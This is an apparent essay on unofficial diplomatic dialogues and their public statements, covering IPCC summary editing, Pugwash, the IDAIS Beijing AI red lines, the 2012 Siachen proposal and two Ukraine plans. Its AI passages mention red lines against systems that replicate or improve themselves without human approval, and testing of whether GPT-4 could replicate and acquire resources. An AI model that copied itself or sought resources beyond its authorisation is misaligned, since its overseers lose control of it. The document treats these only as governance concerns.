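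Governments from 107 countries attended the approval meeting in Berlin, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The figures were awkward because they showed emissions growing fastest in middle-income countries. The philosopher John Broome, one of the report's authors, described the end of the argument in an account quoted in Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*. Other countries strongly opposed deleting the figures from the summary but couldn't prevent it without consensus. By 4:15 in the morning the group was running out of compromises, and Saudi Arabia "got its way completely". The information stayed in the full report, but the Center for American Progress notes that the summary is the part people see.

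Giving everyone a veto therefore shifts influence from the drafter to the most determined objector. In a Track II dialogue, this happens only if the convener can't publish without the objector's agreement. The editing was also less political than this may suggest. Mach and colleagues counted 886 changes to another 2014 summary, on the impacts of climate change. The scientists had made 598 of them before the meeting in response to written comments, most often to make the text clearer or more rigorous. Changes to make the text more relevant to policy became more common at the meeting itself. Mach and colleagues relied on their own close knowledge of the process to classify the changes by purpose, and an outsider might have classified some differently.

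How a meeting is run can matter as much as its subject. Two of the 2014 summaries had a box on a sensitive topic, the part of the UN climate treaty about preventing dangerous climate change. The box in the summary on impacts survived long discussions and grew by a third, but governments deleted the other one. Mach and colleagues think the chairs' handling of the meetings plays a prominent part in such differences, but comparing texts can't establish that.

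Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied the stage before the plenary, when scientists are still writing the text. In the 2022 summary on cutting emissions, they found that a section's authors were more likely to accept a comment if it came from their own country's government. They don't think governments pressured anyone, because authors who worked for a government showed no such favouritism. They suspect that academics have career reasons to keep their own government happy.

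Crippa and Bayer found no sign of this in an experiment. They surveyed 225 IPCC authors and varied at random which government had supposedly sent a comment, and it made no difference. They argue that real authors decide in teams and can justify their choices from the full report, which makes favouritism harder to see. That may be right, but governments may also consult their own scientists before they comment, in which case the comments would simply fit those scientists' sections better.

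A convener would be wise to draw the secretariat from more than one side, as the Singapore Consensus did. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the bias turns out to be small.

### A study that someone could do now

No government was monitoring Tessler's volunteers, and they had no colleagues at home to face afterwards, so they could endorse a compromise without consequences. The IPCC's texts were written under such political pressures, but comparing two versions of a text shows what changed but not why. Drafts from Track II dialogues, together with the comments on them, would provide some of the missing evidence.

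To test whether it matters who drafts, a researcher would need a full record of the drafting, including what participants wanted before they saw any text. The secretariat of the Singapore Consensus may have hundreds of comments on file, and Asilomar's surviving papers could serve as a trial run. Two people who don't know which side each comment came from would then sort the comments by type and record whether the penholder accepted each one.

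The sorting is important, because raw acceptance rates can mislead. Suppose that each side sends 80 comments:

| | Accepted requests for clearer wording | Accepted requests for changes of substance | All accepted comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 42 of 60 | 6 of 20 | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Side B | 14 of 20 | 18 of 60 | 32 of 80 (40%) |

The penholder accepted 70% of each side's requests for clearer wording and 30% of each side's requests for changes of substance. Side B had a smaller share of its requests accepted overall only because more of them were for changes of substance, and this makes the penholder seem to favour side A.

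The researcher could also mark whether each comment would move the text toward or away from the convener's earlier public statements. If the penholder accepted 70% of the comments that moved it closer and 30% of similar comments that moved it away, that would be fairly strong evidence that the convener was steering the text. The best comparison would come from a series of meetings in which the penholder changed while most participants stayed the same.

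Such a study would miss objections that people never wrote down because they expected the penholder to reject them. It would also cover only dialogues whose conveners agreed to share their files, and a convener who overruled half the participants has little reason to agree. If the researcher found steering even in these dialogues, it would probably be more common in the others.

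## When does a public statement help the dialogue?

Control over the draft matters only if the group publishes something, and it doesn't have to. Most of Kelman's workshops never produced a text. Publishing takes time and reduces the group's privacy somewhat, so a group that does it should expect some benefit.

### What a group can gain

A public statement may help by showing each side, publicly, that the other side's experts share its concern. Guest and colleagues made this argument about AI in a 2023 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They feared that American and Chinese developers might both skip safety measures because each expected the other not to reciprocate. A published account of a meeting, which they call a readout, could weaken that expectation by creating common knowledge. People have common knowledge of a fact when they all know it and know that the others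 know it.

The head of an American laboratory may already suspect that Chinese researchers worry about losing control of AI as much as she does, but hesitate to delay a model because her board doesn't know this and would think her naive. If twenty Chinese and Western scientists have signed a public statement expressing that worry, she can show it to her board, and her counterpart in Beijing can do the same. But neither can infer that the other's employer or government will act, because the statement is evidence about what experts think, and experts seldom decide when to release a model.

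The gain from a public statement also depends on what people already knew. Guest and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts in China had signed two earlier open letters, one from the Future of Life Institute and one from the Center for AI Safety. Anyone who had read the lists of signatories knew that some Chinese experts were worried. A later joint statement could add only that Chinese and Western experts had talked to each other and agreed on particular measures.

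Publishing can also give officials wording to borrow that people from rival states have already argued over. The next meeting can start from the last text. Participants have something to show their employers, and the convener has something to show funders, who can't observe a frank conversation. Guest and colleagues add that a readout can list the questions participants were unsure about, to direct research and funding to them.

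They advised organisers only to "consider" a readout, which nobody would have to sign, and expected "much of the influence" of a dialogue to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations. Heide, one of the three, later led the Safe AI Forum, and the report has the same date as the press release for the first IDAIS statement, so it shows what people close to the organisers hoped for. Pugwash has published statements for much longer, and its history is a better guide to what happens after a statement is published.

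### A statement that came before the dialogue

Pugwash grew out of a public statement that its signatories never met to discuss. In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned about the hydrogen bomb in a BBC broadcast. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013) uses Russell's letters to trace what happened next. The physicist Max Born, who had just won a Nobel Prize, suggested that laureates from several countries sign a similar warning. Russell took the idea to Albert Einstein, who told him to take the lead.

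Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, was one of the signatories and later ran Pugwash as its secretary general. He recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) that Einstein asked Russell to draft the text and send it to him for signature. Einstein signed in April 1955, days before he died. Russell then looked for other signatories from both the left and the right, preferably Nobel laureates. Eleven people signed, including Russell.

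Russell convened the signatories and wrote the statement, and most of them received a finished text. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and a Communist, got him to add a call for scientists to "assemble in conference". Russell wasn't keen on a conference at first, but he particularly wanted a Communist to sign. Born had less success. Russell didn't answer two of his letters, and forgot to include his name when he released the manifesto.

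People who refuse to sign a statement rarely record their reasons, but several who refused to sign Russell's wrote to him to explain. The physicist Niels Bohr asked "what relevant new information its declaration could contain", since the dangers were common knowledge. Lord Adrian, the Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, agreed that the public didn't need scientists to point them out. Homi Bhabha was collecting data in India on the effects of nuclear weapons and thought signing first would prejudice the work. The German chemist Otto Hahn objected that some of the other signatories were Communists. Alexander Haddow, a cancer researcher, sympathised but couldn't subscribe to "every individual word". After the release he wrote to Russell again, wondering whether he had failed in his duty.

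Bohr's question is a good one for any group that plans to publish. He was largely right about the manifesto's content, since little of what it said about the bomb was new to informed readers. The list of names was newer, because Russell, a well-known anti-Communist, had signed beside Joliot-Curie, a Communist. But only one signatory, Leopold Infeld of Poland, lived in a communist country, and nobody from the Soviet Union signed. The manifesto could therefore show that Western scientists of different politics agreed, but it was much weaker evidence of opinion in Moscow.

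Russell booked a small room for the press conference in July 1955 but had to move it to the largest hall in the building. Hundreds of letters and cables followed. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, praised the "brilliant statement" in a letter to Russell and offered to pay for the conference at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia.

Eaton's letter is unusually good evidence of a statement's effect, because he gave the manifesto as his reason for writing. But Nickerson reports that Eaton had decided in 1954 to turn his house in Pugwash into a retreat for intellectuals. He would probably have paid for meetings of some kind anyway, and the manifesto led him to fund this one.

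Publicity was less effective at attracting participants. The organisers sent 64 invitations, 30 scientists accepted, and 22 came. Many of the others had previous engagements, though some suspected that the conference was politically biased.

### What the first conference published

The 22 scientists, from ten countries, met from 7 to 10 July 1957. Rotblat writes that the organisers thought the meeting more likely than not to break up in disagreement. It ended instead with a joint text, Pugwash (1957), which the organisers released the next day. They described it as "unanimously adopted" by the twenty scientists they listed. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb project, and the Canadian physicist John Foster attended but aren't on the list. The organisers didn't explain why in the release, so the text may not have had the support of everyone at the meeting.

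Three committees each wrote a report, and the main text summarised their conclusions. The participants admitted that their political differences made it hard to agree on a statement about controversial matters. They also said they had tried not to emphasise technical points that either bloc would find unwelcome, which most groups do without telling their readers.

The result was still fairly specific. The participants estimated that the radiation hazard from past nuclear tests was small compared with natural hazards, but wanted close attention paid to it. They concluded that a general nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people outright. They thought the greatest danger was a war between two smaller countries in which Russia and America intervened on opposite sides, and they argued that even small agreements in limited fields could be very important.

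Scientists at the third conference, in Austria in September 1958, built on the estimate about nuclear tests. They compared what the first conference had agreed with the findings of a United Nations committee that had studied radiation since then. They said the tests would claim "a significant number of victims" in present and future generations, although the genetic damage still appeared small compared with that from natural causes. They could revise one finding and keep the rest, as the Singapore group did in 2026.

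McMaster Library's *The First Pugwash Conference* describes the 1957 statement as a basis for future meetings and an early step towards détente, the later easing of tension between the blocs. The 1958 text supports the first claim, but the second is much harder to show. Even for the first, the published text wasn't the only source of continuity between meetings, since Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist, had worked out the agenda for the first conference by 1955 and went on organising the later ones.

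### Three kinds of meeting

After the first conference, Rotblat and Rabinowitch had no guidelines for what Pugwash should do next. They sent American and British scientists a questionnaire with three options:

- **Type A:** a large meeting on general problems, which would issue resolutions to the whole world.
- **Type B:** a smaller meeting in which scientists would clarify their own thinking and study the social effects of science.
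- **Type C:** a still smaller meeting on immediate political problems, aimed mainly at influencing governments.

Most respondents wanted type B or type C meetings, in about equal numbers, and only a few wanted type A. The organising committee argued about the choice for two days in London in December 1957. Szilard wanted type C and Rabinowitch wanted type B. The committee decided to hold both, at different times, and to hold type A meetings only rarely.

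The replies suggest that scientists wanted Pugwash mainly for discussion among themselves and with governments, but they don't show that scientists opposed publishing. The sample was small and included no Soviet scientists. The options also combined the size of a meeting with its purpose and audience. A physicist who disliked the idea of a thousand delegates passing resolutions might have welcomed a two-page statement from a group of twenty, but had no way to say so.

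The 1958 conference combined the types. About seventy participants from twenty countries talked at Kitzbühel for six days. They then went to Vienna, where ten of them spoke to nearly 10,000 people, and issued the Vienna Declaration. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes a painstaking drafting process that took several drafts and closely involved Rabinowitch and Rotblat. The declaration set out what Pugwash was for, which a new organisation needed to settle anyway.

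The committee then tried to find out how many other scientists agreed. In March 1959 it sent the declaration to "many thousands" of them, with a letter (Russell, 1959) and a new questionnaire. Recipients could say whether they approved of the declaration and whether it was a proper basis for future work. Rotblat reports that thousands endorsed it.

That was an achievement for a body less than two years old, and the replies were useful for finding supporters, but they don't show what scientists in general thought. Someone who disliked the declaration had little reason to fill in a form and post it to London. Also, the first question on the form was whether scientists had a responsibility to be concerned with the social and political effects of science, and few people would answer no.

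In later decades the leadership often spoke in its own name. Pugwash's website attributes the Dagomys Declaration, issued at the 38th conference in 1988, to the Pugwash Council, the organisation's governing body. The Council also issued a statement in 1999 on the treaty to ban nuclear tests. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Rotblat published a response under his name alone. A Council statement lets the organisation respond to events without collecting everybody's signature. But outsiders can't treat it as the view of each person who attended a conference, as they could with the 1957 statement, which carried twenty names.

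### The charge of Soviet propaganda

In the 1950s the Soviet government was building up its nuclear arsenal while calling on the rest of the world to disarm. Pugwash wanted nuclear disarmament too, so critics in the West portrayed it as a tool of Soviet propaganda. In May 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited its conferences.

Rotblat replies that the Soviet government did try to use Pugwash, but failed. His main example is a congress on disarmament that Moscow planned for 1960. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked the Pugwash committee to send delegates. Some members were inclined to agree, but Rotblat argued that taking part would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. He says Topchiev took him aside afterwards and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Rotblat adds that Western governments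 later tried to use Pugwash as well.

If the story is accurate, it suggests that a loyal Soviet participant valued Pugwash's independence more than one propaganda success. But the only source is Rotblat, who helped found the organisation and ran it for years. The story also addresses only part of the charge. Kraft and Sachse have no doubt that Moscow saw Pugwash as a way to advance its interests. Governments in the Soviet bloc chose scientists they considered politically reliable, briefed them before conferences and debriefed them afterwards.

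The text of the Vienna Declaration also suggests that it was not a vehicle for Soviet policy. A statement written for that purpose would probably have supported complete disarmament with little discussion of inspection. The Vienna Declaration instead warned that large stocks of nuclear weapons had made fully reliable controls extremely difficult, "perhaps impossible", and that nations would first need political agreements and some experience of cooperation to build trust. It also welcomed a recent finding by official experts in Geneva that a network of stations could detect nuclear tests. The American, British and Soviet governments had all approved that finding.

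Moscow could still benefit from such a text, for instance by pointing to Western scientists who wanted tests to end. But a government can benefit from a statement it didn't control. To show control, a critic would need to find a sentence that participants believed to be false, or an important point that they dropped because Soviet members demanded it.

In the Geneva example, the official experts had finished their work before the scientists met in Austria, so Pugwash was following the governments. Kraft and Sachse think any wider influence was probably indirect, but they find it difficult to establish because Pugwash's leaders did much of their business in person or by telephone and kept only brief minutes. In their account, Western governments became interested in the conferences in the early 1960s because they allowed confidential talks with people close to the Soviet leadership. This fits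 Guest and colleagues' emphasis on private contacts.

### Where the Beijing red lines went

Of IDAIS's statements, the list of five red lines that the group published in Beijing in March 2024 is the most likely to have had influence. Several later texts and organisations resemble it or have links to it. These relationships can take three forms, which are easy to confuse. A later text may use similar words, it may cite the list, or there may be evidence that it would have been different without the list.

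The closest match in a government text came ten weeks later, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and the European Union warned about systems that might replicate and adapt without explicit human approval. The first Beijing red line contains almost the same condition. But the ministers did not cite IDAIS, and China did not endorse their statement. The officials who had heard the scientists present their red lines in Beijing were Chinese, so if that presentation had led to the similar wording, the closest match should have appeared in a Chinese document.

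In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that future AI might copy itself and seek external power. Both dangers are on the Beijing list. The idea could plausibly have come from the officials' meeting with the scientists six months earlier, but the framework doesn't credit IDAIS, and it describes these dangers as future risks without setting red lines.

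Both texts could have drawn on older work. In March 2023, a year before the Beijing meeting, OpenAI reported that outside testers had examined whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources. Yoshua Bengio signed the Beijing statement and chaired the interim scientific report that governments received before the Seoul summit, so he may have carried ideas from one group to the other. But he would have known about self-replication without IDAIS, and so would most of the experts governments consulted.

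In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI models. It sets "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The framework resembles the Venice statement even more than the Beijing one, because the Venice group had already combined red lines with early-warning thresholds.

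The laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting that same month, so its staff certainly knew the IDAIS texts, and a citation would add little. It is harder to know whether the framework would have looked different without IDAIS. Companies had promised in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risks, and several Western developers already had frameworks with a similar structure. The dialogue may have contributed the vocabulary while the idea of thresholds came from industry.

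IDAIS is linked to China's AI safety association mostly through people. Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It brings together institutions including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and people from all three have signed IDAIS statements. Fu Ying, who spoke about the association in Paris, had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice five months earlier.

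These people may well have become more convinced at IDAIS meetings that China needed such a body, and they would have known whom to work with abroad. But Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes in November 2023, and a year later a group of countries formed an international network of institutes without China, so Chinese experts would have had a strong reason to create a counterpart even without the dialogues. The Venice proposal for cooperation between national safety authorities is also a more plausible influence than a list of prohibited AI behaviours, which includes no proposal to found an association.

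The clearest citation comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The text that people signed in September 2025 doesn't list any red lines, but the organisers gave examples on the accompanying website. One was a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, which the organisers credited to a consensus statement by Chinese and American scientists. This is good evidence that campaigners took a sentence from the Beijing text and found it useful to say that scientists from both countries had agreed on it.

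It is weaker evidence that IDAIS caused the campaign. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley hosted the first IDAIS meeting and later helped to organise the Global Call. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Mary Robinson signed both the call and the Venice statement. When one group of friends and colleagues supports an idea in three places, an outsider may count three endorsements. A dialogue might also be expected to produce this overlap, because its participants are supposed to take ideas home, but these participants brought many of those ideas with them.

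A researcher could test for influence by interviewing the people who drafted the later texts and asking to see earlier versions. If "without explicit human approval" entered the Seoul draft after someone circulated the Beijing statement, the case for influence would be strong. If the phrase was already there in February 2024, the two texts probably share a source. No public record appears to settle this. The evidence so far supports saying that the Beijing group gave others a convenient text with Chinese and Western names on it and that at least one campaign used it, but not that the text changed what a government did.

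### When the benefits are most likely

The evidence is strongest for effects on the dialogue itself. The manifesto brought Pugwash a funder, and the 1957 estimate gave the scientists in Austria a finding to revise. A statement can give a later meeting something to revise only if the group has set a date for that meeting and the text is specific enough to correct with new evidence. A general appeal for cooperation can't go out of date, so the next meeting has nothing to update.

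How much the public learns from a joint statement depends largely on who signs it. A statement is most informative when outsiders doubt that the other side's experts agree, and when those experts have standing at home. The list of eleven signatures with none from the Soviet Union was less informative in this respect than the 1957 list, which had three Soviet names. Readers learn less from a fifth statement by much the same people than from the first, unless the group has agreed on something new.

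Officials are most likely to use a statement's wording if they already need it. The US government committee that adopted the overnight draft from Asilomar had to set rules for laboratories and had none. As far as anyone has reported, the Chinese officials who heard the Beijing red lines had no such decision to make that week. A convener who wants to influence policy should therefore find out before the meeting which office is about to write a rule, when it will write it, and whether any participant can call someone there.

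## When does a public statement harden positions or expose participants?

Publishing a joint statement gives opponents at home a text to attack and often the names of people to blame. The best-documented example is a 2012 proposal by retired Indian and Pakistani officers and diplomats to withdraw both armies from the Siachen Glacier. A month after the conveners published it, the Indian co-chair reportedly asked a critic whether he still considered the group's work treason.

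### What the group agreed about Siachen

The Siachen glacier lies in the Karakoram mountains, beyond the point where the agreed line between India and Pakistan in Kashmir ends. India occupied it in April 1984 and holds the Saltoro Ridge, which overlooks the Pakistani positions. *Demilitarisation of the Siachen Conflict Zone* (Kanwal, 2012) reports that altitude and weather caused most of the casualties, even at the height of the fighting. An avalanche in April 2012 killed 130 Pakistani army personnel at one headquarters.

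Mutual withdrawal was not a new or especially radical idea when the unofficial group took it up. The Indian and Pakistani governments had talked about it for years but disagreed about what should come first. India wanted a joint record of present positions before anyone moved, so that it would have evidence if Pakistan later seized an empty post. Pakistan feared that the record would legitimise India's occupation. According to Dawn's *Siachen* (2013), officials finished the text of an agreement at about ten one night in November 1992 and planned to sign it in the morning, but the leader of the Indian team was then told not to go ahead.

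The University of Ottawa and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, organised the new talks on military confidence-building measures (CBMs). The Atlantic Council's *India-Pakistan Military CBMs project Phase 1 Final Report* (2012) lists eleven Indians and ten Pakistanis, nearly all of them retired officers or senior officials. They met in Dubai in November 2011, Bangkok in February 2012 and Lahore in September 2012. Smaller working groups met in Chiang Mai and Palo Alto in between.

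The Atlantic Council's *Siachen Proposal* (2012) set out the resulting package. India and Pakistan would jointly record their positions, exchange the records and withdraw on an agreed timetable, while a joint commission settled where the line would run. Their helicopters would fly in pairs to photograph the empty posts. Each side would keep the option of "punitive action" if the other broke its commitments.

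Vice Admiral A.K. Singh, an Indian participant, wrote in a newspaper column republished by the Atlantic Council that the Pakistanis worried India would stop talking once it had its record of positions. The group therefore tied the record to the rest of the package. It also helped that the proposal has the two sides "record" positions, because Pakistan disliked India's usual term, "authentication."

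Neither document names a drafter. The working groups probably did some of the writing, since the proposal includes detailed annexes on phases of withdrawal and methods of inspection. One annex refers to an Annex 3, but there are only two annexes, so somebody may have cut or merged a section without checking the rest.

### The announcement

At Lahore the group adopted its report and agreed to make it public, hoping to stimulate discussion. The co-chairs were also to give it to their governments. On 2 October, a week after the meeting, the conveners announced that the participants had "adopted by consensus" both the report and the Siachen proposal.

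The Atlantic Council's announcement (2012) gave e-mail addresses for two contacts: General Jehangir Karamat, a former Pakistani army chief, and Air Chief Marshal Shashi Tyagi, a former head of the Indian Air Force. The University of Ottawa's version, *India–Pakistan experts agree on confidence-building measures at Lahore meeting* (2012), was issued a day later and added Peter Jones, the professor who had helped run the project. Until then, an angry Indian reader could use the announcement to write to a retired Indian officer but not to the organisers.

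Participants may not have expected the text to come out so soon. Christiansen, who interviewed people from Jones's dialogues between India and Pakistan for *Diplomacy Becomes Them* (2019), writes that the proposal was "prematurely released". This seems to conflict with the group's report, which records the decision to publish. Both could be true if the participants had agreed to publication but wanted time to prepare people at home, though neither source says so. Christiansen is also close to the case, since Jones was one of his thesis supervisors and gave him work on the dialogues. His interviews are better evidence of how the members felt afterwards, but the report is a better source for what the group decided in Lahore.

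### The attack in India

Eleven days after the announcement, Fair Observer's *The Siachen Story* (2012) accused the Indian government of making a secret deal. The article claimed, without giving a source, that India and Pakistan had "signed an agreement" in Lahore although four Indian members had serious doubts: a retired army officer, a retired navy officer, a former diplomat and someone who had worked in intelligence.

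The claim is partly plausible. A.K. Singh was the only Indian naval officer on the list, so if the article is right, he must have been one of the four. In his column that month, he did ask why India should withdraw when it held the high ground and had lost 814 soldiers there. But he wrote that the group had agreed only on *how* to withdraw, and that the government would have to decide *why* and *when*. He considered the group's proposals "doable". He therefore doubted the policy but could support the plan as a method for carrying it out.

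The published proposal says that both sides "should agree to withdraw", but doesn't say that the group had left open whether withdrawal was a good idea. If Singh described the group's understanding correctly, one more sentence saying so would have made the text more accurate and given the group's Indian members a much better defence.

The suspicion of a government deal was wrong in its details but not absurd. The team included a former foreign secretary and a former senior intelligence official, and it had requested and received briefings from the foreign ministry and the military. To an outsider, this looked like preparation for official talks. On 11 November, *Is Congress slyly selling out on Siachen?* (Sandhya Jain Archive, 2012) reported fears among nationalists that the government was covertly giving in to American pressure. Two of the project's supporters were in fact American public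 bodies, the US Institute of Peace and a centre at the National Defense University. The conveners were right to name both in the announcement, but being open about the money didn't stop people from drawing conclusions.

Several critics mistook the meetings' two conveners for a single organisation, the "Atlantic Council of Ottawa". Others claimed, without offering evidence, that the Pakistani military had paid for the talks.

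### What the participants answered

The best-known defence was reported by an opponent of the project, Lieutenant General Katoch, a retired officer who had already attacked the proposal. Indian Defence Review's *Discussion on Siachen De-militarization with Air Chief Marshal Tyagi, Co-chair Track-II* (2012) gives "the gist" of their conversation on 2 November. In Katoch's account, Tyagi said that nobody had signed anything, that the text was "really an account of what was discussed", and that the members had given their individual views and he had no control over them. Katoch objected that the document referred to agreement. There is no recording or reply from Tyagi to check this against, and Katoch adds hostile comments throughout.

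If the account is accurate, Tyagi was right about the signatures, because the documents list the participants but are unsigned. He was also partly right about the rest, because much of the general report describes a discussion, including points on which there was no consensus. But his description made the text sound weaker than it was, because the Siachen proposal recommends a course of action and the announcement says that the participants adopted it.

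Adopting a text without signatures is supposed to spare individuals from answering for it. That protection failed here because the conveners published the participants' names with the report. Hostile readers treated the list as signatures, and a second article in Indian Defence Review repeated the claim that the Indian side had signed an agreement.

Brigadier Gurmeet Kanwal, another participant, defended the content instead. Critics feared that Pakistan would occupy the empty posts or hand territory to China. Kanwal replied that small patrols couldn't survive at that altitude for more than a few days without helicopters, which India could detect and shoot down. He added that India would keep reserves nearby and could destroy any bunker Pakistan occupied. He also wrote that the record of present positions would come first, which was India's long-standing demand. The group's text says only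 that the measures are "inter-linked", so Kanwal was explaining an ambiguous package in the way Indian readers would most easily accept.

Jones replied in The Hindu on 5 January 2013, three months after the announcement. He complained that critics called Track II both useless and a sinister plot, often "in the same breath". He also suggested that some opponents deliberately confuse it with a back channel to discredit ideas they dislike. His article is a good general defence of Track II, but he didn't discuss the decision to publish, the word "agreed", or the timing, which the organisers most needed to defend.

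The most thoughtful criticism came from Premvir Das, a retired naval officer who takes part in Track II dialogues. His *Track II and Siachen* argues that members may air their own views but should not take positions far from those they held in office, or substantially inconsistent with their government's. Das thought such meetings should supplement official talks by improving understanding. The Lahore group had agreed on nearly the opposite, writing in its report that Track II should "push ahead" of official talks and explore ideas that officials cannot yet discuss. By Das's standard, the Indian members acted improperly even if the plan was sound, while by the group's standard, a proposal that the government already accepted would have been pointless.

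### Why Pakistan stayed calm

The same text caused no controversy in Pakistan. One participant told Christiansen that this was because the Pakistani members had talked to officials and the media beforehand. The Indian members had also briefed officials, and one said that the proposal caused no "ruffles" among those officials. But this had not prepared the public, and the generals in the Indian group still got what a colleague called "a kick up their arse" from the media and from serving officers.

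This may be good advice for other groups, but preparation is only one possible explanation. The plan asked India to leave the high ground, so Indians had more to object to. Pakistan's army chief had also said publicly in April that he wanted the issue resolved, so the Pakistani members were close to his position, while the Indian military had told Tyagi's team that it opposed demilitarisation. Careful preparation in Delhi might have made the attacks milder, but probably wouldn't have prevented them.

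The dialogue survived the Siachen episode. In October 2013, the University of Ottawa announced that another group of retired Indian and Pakistani officials and academics, also working with Jones, had reached a consensus on nuclear stability (University of Ottawa, 2013). But Christiansen, who joined the work later, found that participants still brought up the episode regularly and with some anguish.

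### Two plans for Ukraine

In August 2014 *The Atlantic* published a list of 24 steps to address the conflict in Ukraine, by American and Russian experts who had met on the Finnish island of Boisto. No Ukrainians took part, whereas the Indians and Pakistanis came from the countries whose soldiers would have to move. Thomas Graham, a former White House adviser on Russia, led the Americans. Alexander Dynkin, the head of a Moscow research institute, led the Russians, who included a former director of the foreign intelligence service.

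The experts called the text an agenda, and some of its steps were only subjects for discussion, such as the legal questions about Crimea, which Russia had annexed in March. In its headline, the magazine called the text a plan to resolve the crisis. Many readers would have relied on somebody else's summary to learn what the experts had agreed, as with the red lines from Beijing.

One step asked the United States and Russia to respect Ukraine's non-aligned status, as Ukrainian law then defined it. People who wanted Ukraine to join NATO could object to this step, and even people who liked the terms could object that two outside powers shouldn't be drawing them up for Ukraine. A defender could reasonably reply that the pledge would bind only the outsiders and that it deferred to Ukraine's own law. But Ukraine's parliament gave up the non-aligned status in December, four months later. A Ukrainian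 participant might have warned the others that the law was unlikely to last.

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a network of former officials and experts, released *Twelve Steps Toward Greater Security in Ukraine and the Euro-Atlantic Region* in February 2020, as the Munich Security Conference opened. The group's leaders included the former US senator Sam Nunn, the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov, and Wolfgang Ischinger, who chaired the conference. A few Ukrainians signed the statement, including the former diplomat Oleksandr Chalyi, but none of them represented the government in Kyiv.

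Several of the steps were practical, such as clearing mines and tracing missing people. The twelfth was a national dialogue in Ukraine about identity, including history, language and minorities, which would take account of views from neighbouring countries, including Russia. Former American diplomats and other specialists attacked the statement on the website of the Atlantic Council, the think tank that had helped convene the Siachen talks. They thought it treated a war that Russia had started as largely a problem among Ukrainians.

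A proposal to consult Russia about Ukrainian identity would have been just as objectionable in an anonymous paper, so the signatories could not meet the objection by saying that they spoke only for themselves. Publication did add a problem, because Ischinger's two roles made it easy to mistake the text for the conference's plan, although the conference doesn't adopt such statements.

Neither text on Ukraine names its drafters. The attendance lists are more useful because they show who was not there to object. At Boisto, no one represented Ukraine, so no one could refuse to sign on its behalf. The Ukrainians who signed in 2020 could accept the twelfth step for themselves, but their consent was weak evidence that other Ukrainians would accept it.

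### How publication does harm

A compromise can look like a concession because readers notice what their own side gives up more than what it gets. The Siachen package would have given India a joint record of positions, but Indian critics thought Pakistan should have accepted that condition years earlier, so they saw only a withdrawal. India's defence minister had told Parliament that the glacier was an integral part of the country, which made leaving it sound like giving away territory. The proposal applied "notwithstanding the claims of each country", but this standard legal protection reassured few of the critics.

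Private groups can also look official, particularly when their members are retired officials whom the convener chose for their access to government. One critic in Indian Defence Review found it hard to believe that such a senior team would discuss national security without the government's blessing. Foreign governments can make the same mistake. Former US secretary of state George Shultz recalls in his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he more than once had officials tell a foreign government "in no uncertain terms" that Washington had nothing to do with some Track II initiative.

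Such a denial can harden a position if it commits a government that had been undecided. On 10 November 2012 a reporter asked the Indian defence minister whether the government was using Track II on Siachen. The minister reportedly said that it was not and that India's stand had not changed. This is only weak evidence of hardening, because official talks in June had already ended with both sides repeating their positions. The minister would now have to explain his recent public statement if he changed his mind, but there is no sign that he had been about to do so.

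A group may also find it hard to change its own position after publishing it. A later article in Indian Defence Review claims that Tyagi privately admitted that the group had not taken China's presence in the region into account. The source is hostile and the claim is second-hand, but drafts often have such omissions, and a group can fix them at its next meeting. After publication, a new paragraph on China would have looked like an admission that the critics were right. The group also had no obvious occasion to add one, because its report lists terrorism, another border dispute, trust and crisis stability as subjects for the next phase, but not Siachen.

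People the convener didn't invite may be angry about being left out as well as about the text. According to the same article, a journalist in the group accused its critics of resenting their exclusion from the foreign trips. Some may have, but their objections could still be right. Critics also complained that none of the Indian army officers in the group had served on the glacier. If true, that matters because the proposal describes how to empty individual camps and detect anyone who returns.

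One can distinguish harm caused by publication from objections to the content by asking whether the same critic would have objected to the same points in a private memo.

| Objection to the Siachen text | Would it apply to a private memo? |
|---|---|
| India would lose the high ground. | Yes. The military had already told the team this. |
| The team had no mandate to discuss territory. | Yes, from anyone who knew about the meetings. |
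| The government kept the public in the dark. | Yes, and more strongly if the memo later leaked. |
| The text is an agreement that India has signed. | Much less. Officials who received the memo could ask what it was. |
| The named members committed treason. | Hardly at all in public, as long as nobody leaked the names. |

By this test, publication caused less of the opposition than it first appears. The army's objection would have been an obstacle even without publication, and complete secrecy would have made one complaint worse. But publication did harm the participants, because it let strangers accuse them by name. The Indian members also had less to gain from it than the conveners, who wanted a wider discussion.

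Participants' names can become public even when the text stays private. *Track Dialogue* (Raksha Anirveda, 2026), a hostile commentary, describes a Pakistani newspaper report from the summer of 2026 that former diplomats, retired officers and politicians from India and Pakistan had met unofficially in Colombo. It also repeats the names of Indians who were said to have attended. The Indian government denied the reports. In a case like this, participants are exposed without an agreed text to show what they did or didn't support.

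### Risks for Chinese and American AI scientists

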